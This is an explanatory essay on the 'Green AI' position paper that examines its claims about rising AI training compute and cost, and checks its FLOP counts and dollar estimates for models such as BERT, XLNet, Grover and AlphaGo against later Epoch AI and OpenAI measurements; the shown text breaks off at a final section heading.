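# Roy Schwartz's analysis of rising training compute and cost in "Green AI"

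## What the paper argued and the terms it relies on

*Green AI* (2019) is a position paper by four computer scientists, Roy Schwartz, Jesse Dodge, Noah A. Smith and Oren Etzioni, on the rising cost of artificial intelligence research. They did the work at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle that Etzioni then ran. The paper went online as a preprint in July 2019, and a revised version (Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) appeared in the December 2020 issue of *Communications of the ACM*. By then Schwartz had moved to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, whose record of the 2020 version listed 1,172 citations in May 2026.

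The argument starts from growth. The amount of computing behind the best-known AI models had been doubling every few months, and on an estimate by OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, it rose 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. The extra computing did improve the models, but by less and less. Schwartz and colleagues describe the relationship as "at best logarithmic": to repeat a given gain in accuracy, researchers have to multiply the size of the model again. One of their charts follows ResNet, an image-recognition network that comes in several depths. Going from 18 layers to 50 takes about 2.3 times the computing per image and raises accuracy on a standard test from 70.1% to 76.0%. Going on to 152 layers takes another 2.8 times and adds only 2.4 points. (A test score has a ceiling at 100%, so some flattening is inevitable, and the last few points may be the ones a user cares about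 most.)

If each further gain costs more, only people with money can keep making gains. Schwartz and his co-authors wanted "any inspired undergraduate with a laptop" to be able to write papers good enough for the leading conferences, and they thought the trend was making this harder, above all for academics and for researchers in emerging economies. They point out that nobody with a single processor could reproduce the best results of BERT-large, Google's 2018 language model. They infer from prices that researchers are being excluded, but do not count how many have left a field because of cost. They also worried about carbon emissions, citing work by Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum, and this concern inspired their two terms. "Red AI" is research that uses massive computing to gain accuracy. "Green AI" is research that takes the cost of computing into account.

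"Green AI" supports its claim about cost with OpenAI's chart of training compute over time and estimated computing bills for individual models such as BERT-large, Grover and XLNet. It also gives an equation that breaks the cost of a result into the cost of processing one example, the size of the dataset and the number of experiments.

The preprint and the 2020 journal version of "Green AI" differ in substance. The largest models in the preprint had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The journal version added Nvidia's Megatron-LM with over 8 billion, Google's T5 with 11 billion and OpenAI's GPT-3 with 175 billion, more than a hundred times the preprint's maximum after little more than a year. It also changed some of the prices and narrowed a key sentence about exponentially increasing computational cost, from the cost "of research" to the cost "of high-budget research".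 The narrower wording is right because OpenAI had picked results that used a lot of computing for their time.

### Training a network and counting the work

A neural network is a large set of parameters in a particular arrangement, called its architecture. To train it, a computer runs an example, such as a photograph of a dog, through the network to get a prediction. It measures how far the prediction is from the right answer, works backwards to calculate how each parameter contributed to the error, and changes every parameter slightly. It repeats this process through the whole dataset, often several times. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define training compute as the total number of operations this takes.

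Inference is running a model on an input to get a prediction, without changing the model's parameters. Each training step includes an inference plus a backward pass, and OpenAI's calculations counted the two together as three times the work of inference alone. A single inference therefore takes little computation compared with a training run, but a popular product may perform billions of them. According to OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), inference already accounted for most neural network computing. Schwartz and colleagues accept this for commercial products, but most of their examples concern training because, they argue, people train models far more often in research.

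"Green AI" measures computation in floating-point operations, usually called FLOPs. Schwartz and his co-authors write FPO instead because they found the usual term ambiguous. Floating-point numbers are represented by digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. The EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page of definitions, includes any mathematical operation or assignment on such numbers, whereas Schwartz and his co-authors build up their count from additions and multiplications.

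"Green AI" seems to miscount operations in its own chart. The chart puts the 152-layer ResNet at 11.6 billion operations per image. OpenAI gives 11.4 billion for what is evidently the same network, but that figure counts multiply-and-add pairs, and OpenAI doubles it to get FLOP. The chart apparently counts each pair as one operation, contrary to the definition in the paper's text. Its absolute numbers would then be half what they should be, but comparisons between models on the chart would still hold because the factor of two cancels out.

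FLOP is an amount of work, and FLOP per second is a speed. The A100, an AI processor from Nvidia, has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, so Heim and Koessler calculate that it could perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Because numbers of that size are awkward to handle, OpenAI used a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day. This is the work a machine does at 10^15 operations per second for one day (86,400 seconds), or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Like a kilowatt-hour, it is a rate multiplied by a time. At top speed, the A100 would perform about 2.2 petaflop/s-days of work in a week. Processors seldom run at top speed during training, and OpenAI usually assumed a third of it where it could not count operations directly, which would reduce the A100's weekly total to about 0.7 petaflop/s-days.

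The EU's AI Act now treats a general-purpose model by default as one that may pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, or roughly 116,000 petaflop/s-days. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) give several reasons for using compute this way, including that it tracks the money a developer spends.

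Compute tracks cost only at a given moment. As chips improve, a dollar buys more operations, so a tenfold rise in compute over several years means a smaller rise in spending. OpenAI attributed part of its trend to hardware that did more work for the same price. Schwartz and colleagues obscure this distinction when they describe OpenAI's chart as a plot of "training cost", because its vertical axis is in petaflop/s-days, not dollars.

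Growth rates in this field usually come as doubling times. To turn one into growth per year, divide twelve by the doubling time in months, which gives the number of doublings in a year, and raise two to that power:

growth per year = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months means about 3.5 doublings a year, or 11.5-fold annual growth. A doubling time of 5.2 months gives about 5-fold annual growth, and one of two years, the usual statement of Moore's law for computer chips, gives 1.4-fold. The differences compound, so after four years a quantity that doubles every 3.4 months has grown nearly 18,000-fold, while one that doubles every 5.2 months has grown about 600-fold.

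### Experiments and processors

Hyperparameters are settings that researchers choose before training a model, such as the number of layers or the learning rate, which governs how far each step moves the parameters. There is rarely a formula for choosing them, so a team trains the model several times with different settings and compares the results on data set aside for this comparison. A published result may require dozens or thousands of these runs.

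Anyone comparing cost estimates therefore needs to know which runs they include. In an analysis of OpenAI's 2024 spending, the research group Epoch AI separates the final training run, which produces the released version, from the experimental runs that prepare for it. The dollar figures in *Green AI* are for training a finished model, while the equation also includes the experiments.

Cost estimates also depend on which hardware units are counted. Several of the models in the paper ran on tensor processing units, or TPUs, which Google designs for AI and rents out over the internet. The Register's *Meet TPU 3.0* (2018) describes a device with four chips, each with two cores, the parts that do the calculating. Google Cloud's *TPU v3* documentation labels configurations by their number of cores, so a single third-generation device, the smallest unit on offer, is called "v3-8". A report that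 a model trained on "512 TPUs" could therefore mean 512 devices, 512 chips (128 devices) or 512 cores (64 devices), and the first would cost eight times as much as the last.

### The survey of 60 papers

Schwartz and colleagues blame rising costs on the field's habit of rewarding accuracy. Public leaderboards rank systems by their scores and mostly omit the cost of achieving them. The authors admit that this includes their own institute's leaderboards. To measure how common the habit was, they sampled 60 papers from three leading conferences. These were ACL 2018, on language processing, NeurIPS 2018, on machine learning, and CVPR 2019, on computer vision. They recorded whether each paper's authors presented their main contribution as better accuracy, better efficiency, both, or something else.

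Accuracy was the target of 90% of the ACL papers, 80% of the NeurIPS papers and 75% of the CVPR papers. Only 10% at ACL and 20% at CVPR argued for a new efficiency result. NeurIPS differed because 55% of its papers included mathematical statements of how fast a method improves with more steps or more examples, which "Green AI" counted as efficiency, according to a footnote. These theoretical results do not necessarily lower computing costs, but they somewhat weaken the impression that the field hardly cares about efficiency.

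The percentages suggest that the survey covered only 20 papers from each conference, so the true share aiming at accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97% at ACL and from 53% to 89% at CVPR. The order of the three conferences therefore means very little. But about 49 of the 60 papers overall aimed at accuracy, and even a pessimistic estimate from that total is a large majority. The survey is good enough for the narrow question of what researchers advertised in 2018 and 2019.

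The survey is much weaker as an explanation of rising costs. It recorded what each paper claimed, not how much computing it used, and a better idea can improve accuracy without much computing. OpenAI's examples include the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. It used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, less than OpenAI's estimate for the 152-layer ResNet of two years before. The survey also didn't cover earlier years. OpenAI says the growth of compute sped up around 2012, and nobody can tell from papers published in 2018 and 2019 whether researchers cared less about accuracy before then.

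OpenAI instead attributed most of the growth to researchers continually finding ways to run more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. This fits reasonably well with the explanation based on a race for accuracy, which would give researchers a reason to spend money on more chips. But only OpenAI's explanation involves a change over time, which is needed to explain why growth became faster.

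### What the authors proposed, and what they conceded

Schwartz and colleagues propose that researchers report efficiency alongside accuracy, and measure it as the total FLOP used to produce a result, including hyperparameter tuning runs. Unlike running time or electricity use, this number does not depend on the machine, but it leaves out memory use and data transfer between processors. They also want conference reviewers to give credit for work that improves efficiency without improving accuracy.

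Both versions of "Green AI" present Green AI as an option, "not an exclusive mandate", and say that Red AI has taught the field a good deal. The journal version is warmer, calling Red AI work "extremely valuable", though it adds that such work has been "overly dominant". It also defines Green AI more loosely. In 2019 the term meant getting new results without using more computation. By 2020 research only had to take its computation into account and encourage using less, so a large experiment that honestly reported its budget could arguably qualify.

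Only the 2020 text concedes that a team may release an expensive model after training it, so that many other projects can build on it without training it again. This is the most important concession about the price tags, because it means the cost is spread over all those projects. If a thousand projects use the model, each one's share is a thousandth of the original bill, and the price tag greatly overstates what a typical piece of research costs. A group that wants to train a rival model from scratch, or to check whether the original result holds up, still has to pay the full price.

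## How fast training compute grew: the 300,000-fold estimate and later measurements

The paper's first evidence of rising cost is a chart showing a 300,000-fold increase in training compute. Schwartz and colleagues took the chart from *AI and compute*, a 2018 OpenAI post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, so the figure depends on OpenAI's method and choice of models.

### OpenAI's two methods

Amodei and Hernandez plotted 15 results and estimated the compute behind each in one of two ways. The more accurate way is to count operations. They took the work the network does on one training example and multiplied it by the number of examples and the number of passes through the dataset. Their calculation for AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose win in a 2012 competition is often taken as the start of the deep learning boom, runs:

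1.2 million images × 90 passes × 0.75 billion multiply-and-add pairs × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP

The 2 converts pairs to FLOP, and the 3 allows for the backward pass. Dividing by 8.64 × 10^19 gives 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. (The rounded inputs actually multiply to 4.9 × 10^17, so OpenAI presumably started from a slightly lower count per image.)

Where a paper gave too little detail for this, Amodei and Hernandez started from the hardware. They multiplied the number of chips by their top speed, by the training time, and by the fraction of top speed the chips probably reached. AlexNet's creators reported using two GTX 580 graphics processors for five to six days, which gives:

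2 processors × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

The two estimates differ by only about 7%, partly by luck. Using a training time of five or six days instead of the midpoint changes the second estimate to 0.0052 or 0.0063 petaflop/s-days. The assumed GPU utilization of 0.33 is also a rule of thumb, based on OpenAI's experience. For a Google project that searched automatically for good network designs, the two methods gave 22 and 31 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of 2 to 3.

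Errors of that size have a limited effect on the estimated doubling time because the growth is so large. If the estimates for the first and last models on the chart were off by up to a factor of three in opposite directions, the true increase would be between 33,000-fold and 2.7 million-fold, and the doubling time would still be between 2.9 and 4.1 months.

The chart's figure for Google's translation system of September 2016 involves a much bigger guess. The hardware method gives about 2.4 petaflop/s-days, but Google's production version learned from 100 to 1,000 times as much data, in one pass instead of ten, so it needed perhaps 10 to 100 times the compute. OpenAI used a factor of 32, roughly the geometric mean of 10 and 100, and arrived at 79 petaflop/s-days.

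### Five years, not six

A 300,000-fold increase is 18.2 doublings, which take 62 months at 3.4 months each. Starting in September 2012, when AlexNet won its competition, that period ends in November 2017. This fits the title of OpenAI's chart, "AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero", since Google's AI laboratory DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero in October 2017.

The 300,000-fold growth took about five years. The preprint of "Green AI" gives the period as six years in the chart's caption and "from 2012 to 2018" in the abstract, perhaps because OpenAI's post came out in May 2018. The error is small, but it lowers any growth rate calculated from the caption. Growth of 300,000-fold over six years means doubling every four months, or growing about 8-fold a year, while OpenAI's rate is 11.5-fold a year.

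Schwartz and his co-authors also give the endpoint as AlphaZero, confusing it with AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind system that learned only Go. AlphaZero followed in December 2017 and also learned chess and shogi. The confusion is understandable because OpenAI's text mentions the two together.

### Later measurements

Alex Lyzhov made the first serious check of the trend in April 2021, adding recent large models to OpenAI's chart in a short forum post, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021). Lyzhov found that the compute used in the largest training run had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the three years before. GPT-3, the largest run Lyzhov could find, used about 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero. Lyzhov estimated that staying on trend would have taken an experiment roughly 100 times the size of GPT-3. Extending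 a 3.4-month doubling time from AlphaGo Zero gives a far larger shortfall, of several thousand times.

The comments under the post show how uncertain such estimates can be. An earlier forum estimate had put AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the video game StarCraft II, at 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly in line with the trend. Lyzhov thought whoever made it had misread an unclear sentence in DeepMind's announcement and assumed that all 600 versions of the program trained for the full 14 days. Using the later scientific paper, Lyzhov calculated 2 × 10^23. Another commenter, Robi Rahman, pointed out that Lyzhov had confused TPU chips with the four-chip boards that hold them, and corrected the figure to 6 × 10^22, a fortieth of the first estimate.

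Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, used a dataset of 123 notable systems going back to 1952 instead of the handful of record-breakers. They counted only the compute used in each system's final training run. Epoch AI later expanded the dataset, which by May 2024 had 333 compute estimates for models released since 2010. The table converts the main results to growth per year, with statistical intervals in brackets (95% for Sevilla and colleagues, 90% for Epoch AI).

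| Source | Models and period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 compute-heavy results, 2012–2017 | 11.5x | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 31 notable models, September 2012–December 2017 | 9.5x (3.8–19.5) | 3.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 93 notable models, September 2012–February 2022 | 4.3x (3.4–5.5) | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | Notable models, 2010–May 2024 | 4.1x (3.7–4.6) | 5.9 months |
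| Epoch AI | Frontier models, 2010–May 2024 | 5.3x (4.9–5.7) | 5.0 months |
| Epoch AI | Frontier models, 2018–May 2024 | 4.2x (3.6–4.9) | 5.8 months |

The second row shows that Sevilla and colleagues got nearly the same result as OpenAI with twice as many models from the same years, so Amodei and Hernandez do not seem to have miscalculated. But with only five years of data and a few dozen models, the interval is too wide to rule out the slower rate in the row below.

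The estimate in the last row is also uncertain. Epoch AI found strong evidence that growth at the frontier slowed at some point in the 2010s, but the date and size of the slowdown depend on the statistical model. The growth rate also depends on which models count as large. Sevilla and colleagues selected models whose training compute was far above average for their time, first by eye and then with a threshold chosen to match. On Epoch AI's newer data, that definition gives growth of 3.7-fold a year since 2010, while taking the ten largest models at each point in time gives 5.3-fold.

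It is also unclear why growth at the frontier slowed. Epoch AI suggests, though not confidently, that early experiments were tiny compared with the computing available, so researchers could scale up quickly once they saw that it worked, but that past about 10^22 FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build.

### The AlphaGo problem

Much of the disagreement between the estimates comes from two DeepMind programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Master appeared in January 2017 and used about 22 times the training compute of any earlier system. AlphaGo Zero used roughly twice as much as AlphaGo Master that October. In the dataset of Sevilla and colleagues, no system exceeded AlphaGo Zero's training compute for almost four years.

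Extreme points influence a fitted line most when they are at one of its ends. The AlphaGo systems were at the right-hand end of OpenAI's 2018 chart, where they pulled the line up and made growth look faster. In measurements that start from 2017 onwards, the same systems are at the left-hand end and make growth look slower. Lyzhov started measuring near AlphaGo Zero and therefore found almost no growth.

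Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled every 3.7 months up to December 2017 and every 4.5 months after it, but every 5.7 months over the whole period. Growth over the whole period can be slower than in either part only because the trend lines for the two parts do not meet. The first ends at about 10^21 FLOP and the second starts at about 5 × 10^19, a twentieth as high.

Epoch AI left both programs out of its preferred estimate for the frontier because their training was unusual. They learned by playing against themselves, and most of their training compute was used to simulate games to produce data. Including them lowers estimated growth after 2018 from 4.2-fold a year to 3.3-fold. Sevilla and colleagues preferred the interpretation that AlphaGo began a separate class of very large models around 2015, funded by big companies, while the compute used to train ordinary models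 kept growing at its earlier rate. They said they were not confident in this distinction.

The AlphaGo systems could arguably be left out, but that alone would not lower OpenAI's growth rate. Google's translation system, at 79 petaflop/s-days, used about 13,600 times as much compute as AlexNet had four years earlier, which is a doubling every 3.5 months. The 79 petaflop/s-days estimate, however, depends on the 32-fold guess. If the system instead used 2.4 petaflop/s-days, the doubling time from AlexNet would be 5.5 months, close to later measurements.

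### Were language models growing even faster?

Schwartz and colleagues write that "an even sharper trend" is visible in language models, from ELMo through BERT and GPT-2 to XLNet, but they give no rate. The preprint has comparable figures for only two of these models. BERT-large trained on 64 TPU chips for four days, and XLNet, about eight months later, trained on 512 chips for two and a half days. Taken at face value, these figures imply a fivefold increase in chip-days and a doubling time of about 3.4 months. That matches OpenAI's trend but is no sharper, although chip-days don't account for any improvement in the chips.

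Larger samples support the claim better. Epoch AI found that the compute used to train notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year between June 2017 and May 2024, with an interval from 7.4 to 12.2. That is more than twice the rate for notable models of all kinds, though no faster than OpenAI's 11.5-fold. The average also combines two different periods. Among the ten largest language models at each moment, growth slowed to 5-fold a year in about mid-2020, so it must have been well above the average before then. The early GPT models suggest how fast it was, with training compute rising nearly 17,000-fold in two years, from about 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP for GPT-1 in 2018 to about 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3 in 2020.

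So the sentence was probably right when Schwartz and his co-authors wrote it, but they were describing a field that was catching up. Language models had at first used far less training compute than the largest game-playing systems, and their compute could grow faster than the frontier only until they reached it. Epoch AI dates that point to around the release of GPT-3, and language models have largely been the frontier since then.

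### Growth since 2020

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. An undated Epoch AI summary gives a 90% interval of 4-fold to 6-fold a year for the same trend. It lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

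OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since passed it. Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale*, the Italian version of a New York Times article, puts its training compute at nearly 10^27 operations, more than 50 million times the figure for GPT-1. OpenAI called the training run its largest so far and said it used more than 100,000 graphics processors (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026), compared with two for AlexNet.

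The measured growth rate for the GPT series also depends heavily on the starting point. Compute doubled about every 3.9 months from GPT-1 to GPT-6 Astra, close to OpenAI's old trend, but every 6.5 months if the measurement starts from GPT-3.

Training compute did not grow with every GPT model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains the exception. Developers first train a language model to predict text (pre-training), then refine it (post-training), which until recently took about a hundredth as much compute. In 2024 they found ways of training models to reason that made extra post-training far more valuable. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer match a model's performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. OpenAI, under pressure from competitors, applied them to a smaller model instead of spending months on a bigger one.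 GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but the total including experiments probably rose.

"Green AI" is about the compute needed for the best results, and the largest model is often not the best one. Epoch AI noted that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its compute, although the largest runs were growing 5-fold a year. An estimate based only on the largest runs would have overstated how fast the compute used for state-of-the-art results grew in those years.

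### Did cost halt the trend?

Amodei and Hernandez expected cost to limit the growth eventually. In 2018 they thought the largest runs used hardware worth a few million dollars. The world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware, so they thought the trend could continue for "several more years". They warned only against being confident that it would stop soon.

If training compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have doubled about 27 times between October 2017 and July 2025, when Grok 4 was released. AlphaGo Zero used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so a model on that trend would have needed about 5 × 10^31 by then. (OpenAI's own ratio implies about half as much for AlphaGo Zero, which makes little difference here.) Grok 4 used about a hundred-thousandth of the projected amount. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost around $500 million, so at the same cost per FLOP, a run on the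 trend would have cost something like $50 trillion.

Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser made essentially this argument in 2022. According to a summary by Sevilla and colleagues, Lohn and Musser projected training costs forward at OpenAI's rate and concluded that cost, chip supply and engineering difficulty made the growth unsustainable. They added that a slowdown might already have begun. They were right that the 3.4-month doubling time could not last, but training compute kept growing about 5-fold a year rather than levelling off.

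From AlexNet to Grok 4, training compute rose about a billion-fold in just under 13 years, an average doubling time of 5.1 months. Estimates for recent models are less certain than those for AlexNet because companies publish less. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* uses error bands of 3-fold, 10-fold and 30-fold, depending on the evidence. Even a tenfold error in the Grok 4 figure would leave the average between 4.6 and 5.8 months. OpenAI's rate was therefore too fast to describe the longer period. "Green AI" also said, more generally, that compute was growing exponentially and far faster than Moore's law, and this has remained true for seven more years.

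Growth may soon slow further, this time because training runs are nearing an economic limit on their length. Longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth since 2018, but Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense. It expects frontier models to reach that limit around 2027, with an interval from 2025 to 2029. After that, developers would have to add chips faster to maintain the same growth rate.

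## What single models cost: BERT, Grover, XLNet and AlphaGo

A researcher deciding whether to attempt a project needs a figure in dollars, and "Green AI" gives several. Schwartz and his co-authors had no invoices to work from. Their price tags come from other people's estimates, nearly all of which use the same simple product:

price tag = number of processors × hours of training × rental price per processor-hour

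The paper describing a model usually gives the number of processors and the training time, which can be combined with a cloud company's prices to estimate the training cost. For XLNet's cost, the journal version of "Green AI" cites a June 2019 Synced news article, *The Staggering Cost of Training SOTA AI Models*, which also calculates or quotes the costs of BERT and Grover.

### BERT and XLNet

In *BERT* (2018), Google's researchers report training BERT-large on 16 Cloud TPU devices, or 64 chips, for four days. Synced assumed that these were second-generation devices, which Google rented out at $4.50 an hour:

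16 devices × 96 hours × $4.50 = $6,912

Schwartz and colleagues round this to $7,000. It is the price of training the model once.

XLNet, a language model from Carnegie Mellon University and Google, beat BERT on 20 tasks in June 2019. The first version of its paper gave the hardware as 512 third-generation TPU chips, running for about two and a half days. Elliot Turner, an AI entrepreneur, tweeted that this came to $245,000, evidently by multiplying 512 by 60 hours and by Google's price of $8 an hour. But $8 was the price of a device with four chips, so each chip cost $2:

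512 chips × 60 hours × $2 = $61,440

Synced published this correction, and James Bradbury, a Google researcher, made the same one on Twitter. Bradbury added that XLNet's creators might have meant 512 cores, which would have cost only $30,720.

The preprint of "Green AI" came out in July 2019, after the correction, but Schwartz and colleagues still wrote in a footnote that some estimates reached $250,000, with a link to Turner's tweet. They corrected the figure to "more than $60,000" in the journal version.

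By then there was a more expensive XLNet. In the revised *XLNet* paper, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019) again report 512 chips, which rules out cores, but now for about 5.5 days, or $135,168 at $2 per chip-hour. They still trained for 500,000 steps, but used 8,192 text sequences in each step instead of 2,048. They also distinguish their "latest model" from an older version, so they had apparently trained XLNet again rather than found a mistake in the first figure. The $61,440 is therefore a fair estimate for the original model, but the results in the final paper cost more than twice as much.

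### Grover's discount

Grover both writes fake news articles and detects them. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, where the "Green AI" authors also worked, built it to study machine-written propaganda. Both versions of "Green AI" say that its largest model trained on 256 TPU chips for two weeks at a cost of $25,000. But Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, report 256 cores, which is half as much hardware. Their price of $0.30 per core-hour confirms it:

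256 cores × 336 hours × $0.30 = $25,805

With 256 chips the bill would have been about $51,600, so Schwartz and his co-authors copied the right price and the wrong hardware.

Grover's $0.30 per core-hour is less than a third of XLNet's rate for the same generation of processor, which was $2 per chip-hour, or $1 per core-hour. Grover's creators were probably using preemptible machines, which Google rents out cheaply because it can take them back at any moment. Synced mentions a two-week run on one preemptible second-generation device for about $500, a third of the normal price. The table uses Google's standard prices throughout so that the costs are comparable.

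| Model | Core-hours | Price used per core-hour | Resulting price tag | At Google's standard price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 12,288 | $0.56 | $6,912 | $6,912 |
| Grover, largest model | 86,016 | $0.30 | $25,805 | $86,016 |
| XLNet, June 2019 | 61,440 | $1.00 | $61,440 | $61,440 |
| XLNet, revised paper | 135,168 | $1.00 | not in "Green AI" | $135,168 |

The figures in "Green AI" imply that XLNet cost more than twice as much as Grover. If both are priced at the same rate, Grover cost 40% more than XLNet as the paper describes it. Neither price is wrong, and $25,000 is the relevant figure for a patient student who might have got the discount, but a comparison between models has to use one price throughout. This is a good argument for the paper's proposal to report FLOP, which don't depend on price.

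### The $35 million for AlphaGo

By far the largest price in the paper, $35 million for AlphaGo, is attached to the wrong system. In the preprint, Schwartz and colleagues wrote that the best version of AlphaGo needed 1,920 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 280 graphics processors (GPUs) to play a single game of Go, at over $1,000 an hour. In the journal version, they kept the hardware figures but replaced the hourly cost with "an estimated cost to reproduce this experiment of $35,000,000". The only experiment mentioned in that sentence is a game of Go, so one game appears to cost $35 million. At the preprint's rate, that sum would pay for about four years of continuous play.

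The source for the $35 million is a blog post by Dan Huang, *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018), about training that later program. DeepMind had reported how many games the program played but not how many machines played them, so Huang worked backwards. In the smaller of DeepMind's two experiments, each move took about 0.4 seconds on a machine with four TPUs, and the run lasted 72 hours. One machine could therefore make 648,000 moves. The program played 4.9 million games, and Huang assumed 211 moves per game:

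4.9 million games × 211 moves ÷ 648,000 ≈ 1,595 machines

1,595 machines × 4 TPUs × 72 hours × $6.50 ≈ $3.0 million

The larger experiment ran for 40 days and 29 million games, with a network of twice as many layers. Huang assumed that each move took twice as long:

29 million games × 211 moves × 0.8 seconds ≈ 1.36 million machine-hours

1.36 million machine-hours × 4 TPUs × $6.50 ≈ $35.4 million

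The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the $6.50, which Huang took as the hourly price of one TPU. Huang described TPUs as chips, while Google's 2019 TPU prices were for devices with four chips. If the same was true in March 2018, and DeepMind's "4 TPUs" were four chips, Huang made Turner's mistake and the cost estimate drops to about $8.8 million. Huang also assumed that each machine played one game at a time. A machine that switched between several games while waiting for its processors would have needed fewer hours.

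Huang meant the estimate as a ballpark figure for someone outside Google who wanted to repeat the experiment. It left out salaries and the 64 GPUs and 19 CPUs that updated the network. After 36 hours, according to the post, the smaller run was already better than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Those 36 hours would cost about $1.5 million at Huang's prices. "Green AI" says in a footnote that recent versions of AlphaGo are far more efficient, but the $35 million estimate is for one of those recent versions.

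### Renting, owning and buying

Google did not pay the rental prices it charges its cloud customers, which include its profit. Large developers mostly own their hardware or negotiate private deals. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) therefore estimated the cost of training for a developer that owns its hardware. They count the value the hardware loses during each run, plus electricity. They assume that hardware loses about 28% of its value in a year because newer chips make old ones less valuable.

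XLNet's estimated training cost is much lower if it is based on owning the chips rather than renting them. Cottier and colleagues estimate that one third-generation TPU chip cost about $5,300, though this is a rough figure because Google has never sold one. The rest of the server and the network bring the total to about $10,600 per chip. Depreciation is then roughly $0.39 per chip-hour, compared with $2 to rent. At the depreciation rate, the original 60-hour run cost about $12,000, or somewhat less if the chips were no longer new. Epoch AI uses this method in its table of training costs and lists XLNet at $10,000, a sixth of the price in "Green AI". The gap is unusually wide because Google makes its own chips. Across all the models that Cottier and colleagues studied, costs based on rental prices were about twice as high as those based on ownership.

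The same table puts the cost of AlphaGo Zero at $600,000, a sixtieth of Huang's figure. The $600,000 estimate is doubtful too, because the table's compute figure for AlphaGo Zero, 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, is about a two-hundredth of what OpenAI's chart implies. That compute figure may leave out the games the program played against itself.

Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million in hardware depreciation and electricity, but that the hardware cost $800 million to buy. The smaller number is the better measure of what GPT-4 cost, because a company can use the hardware for other models afterwards. A newcomer would have to raise something closer to the full $800 million.

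All these figures leave out staff costs. For GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of the whole development process, including experiments. Research staff accounted for 29–49% of that cost, including equity, computing hardware for 47–64%, and electricity for only 2–6%. The staff figures are rough because they rely on lists of contributors and guesses about how much of their time each person gave. Since electricity is such a small share, a developer trying to save money has little reason to start there, which counts against the hope in "Green AI" that cost and carbon would fall together.

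### Why dollars grow more slowly than compute

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of final training runs grew 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and the end of 2023, with a 90% interval from 2.0 to 2.9. They studied 41 models, each among the ten with the most training compute at its release. Estimates based on rental prices were higher for individual models but grew at almost the same rate, 2.5-fold a year. At 2.4-fold a year, cost doubles about every nine months, while the compute used by frontier models has been doubling every five or six.

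The difference comes from better chips, which provide more compute at roughly no extra cost. Epoch AI estimates that each year since 2018, developers used 1.69 times as many chips for training, ran them for 1.53 times as long, and got 1.41 times as much speed from each. The first two factors together multiply chip-hours by about 2.6 a year, so if the price of a chip-hour stays roughly level, spending should grow at the same rate. That rate is well within the interval that Cottier and colleagues found using a different method.

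In November 2026, Epoch AI put the growth in training costs higher, at 3.5-fold a year. This fits its other current estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows 5-fold a year and that a dollar buys 1.49 times as much chip performance each year, since 5 ÷ 1.49 is about 3.4. The choice of starting point probably explains much of the gap between 2.4 and 3.5. In Epoch AI's cost table, costs grew 2.4-fold a year from AlphaGo Zero in 2017 to Grok 4 in 2025, but 2.9-fold a year when measured from GPT-3, which cost $2 million in 2020. AlphaGo Zero was expensive for its time, so starting from it lowers the growth rate for cost, as it does for compute.

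Grok 4 is the most expensive training run in that table, at about $500 million. A chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, still puts the record in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may have cost more. It used about twice as much compute as Grok 4, which would cost $1 billion at Grok 4's price per operation, or closer to $700 million if chips became cheaper over the year between them.

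Cottier and colleagues had projected a billion-dollar training run by the start of 2027, which now looks about right. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote OpenAI's compute post and now runs Anthropic, expected one sooner. He said in April 2024 that developers were likely to spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that all of OpenAI's final runs that year cost about $500 million combined, so OpenAI, at least, did not spend that much on one.

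### Following gets cheaper

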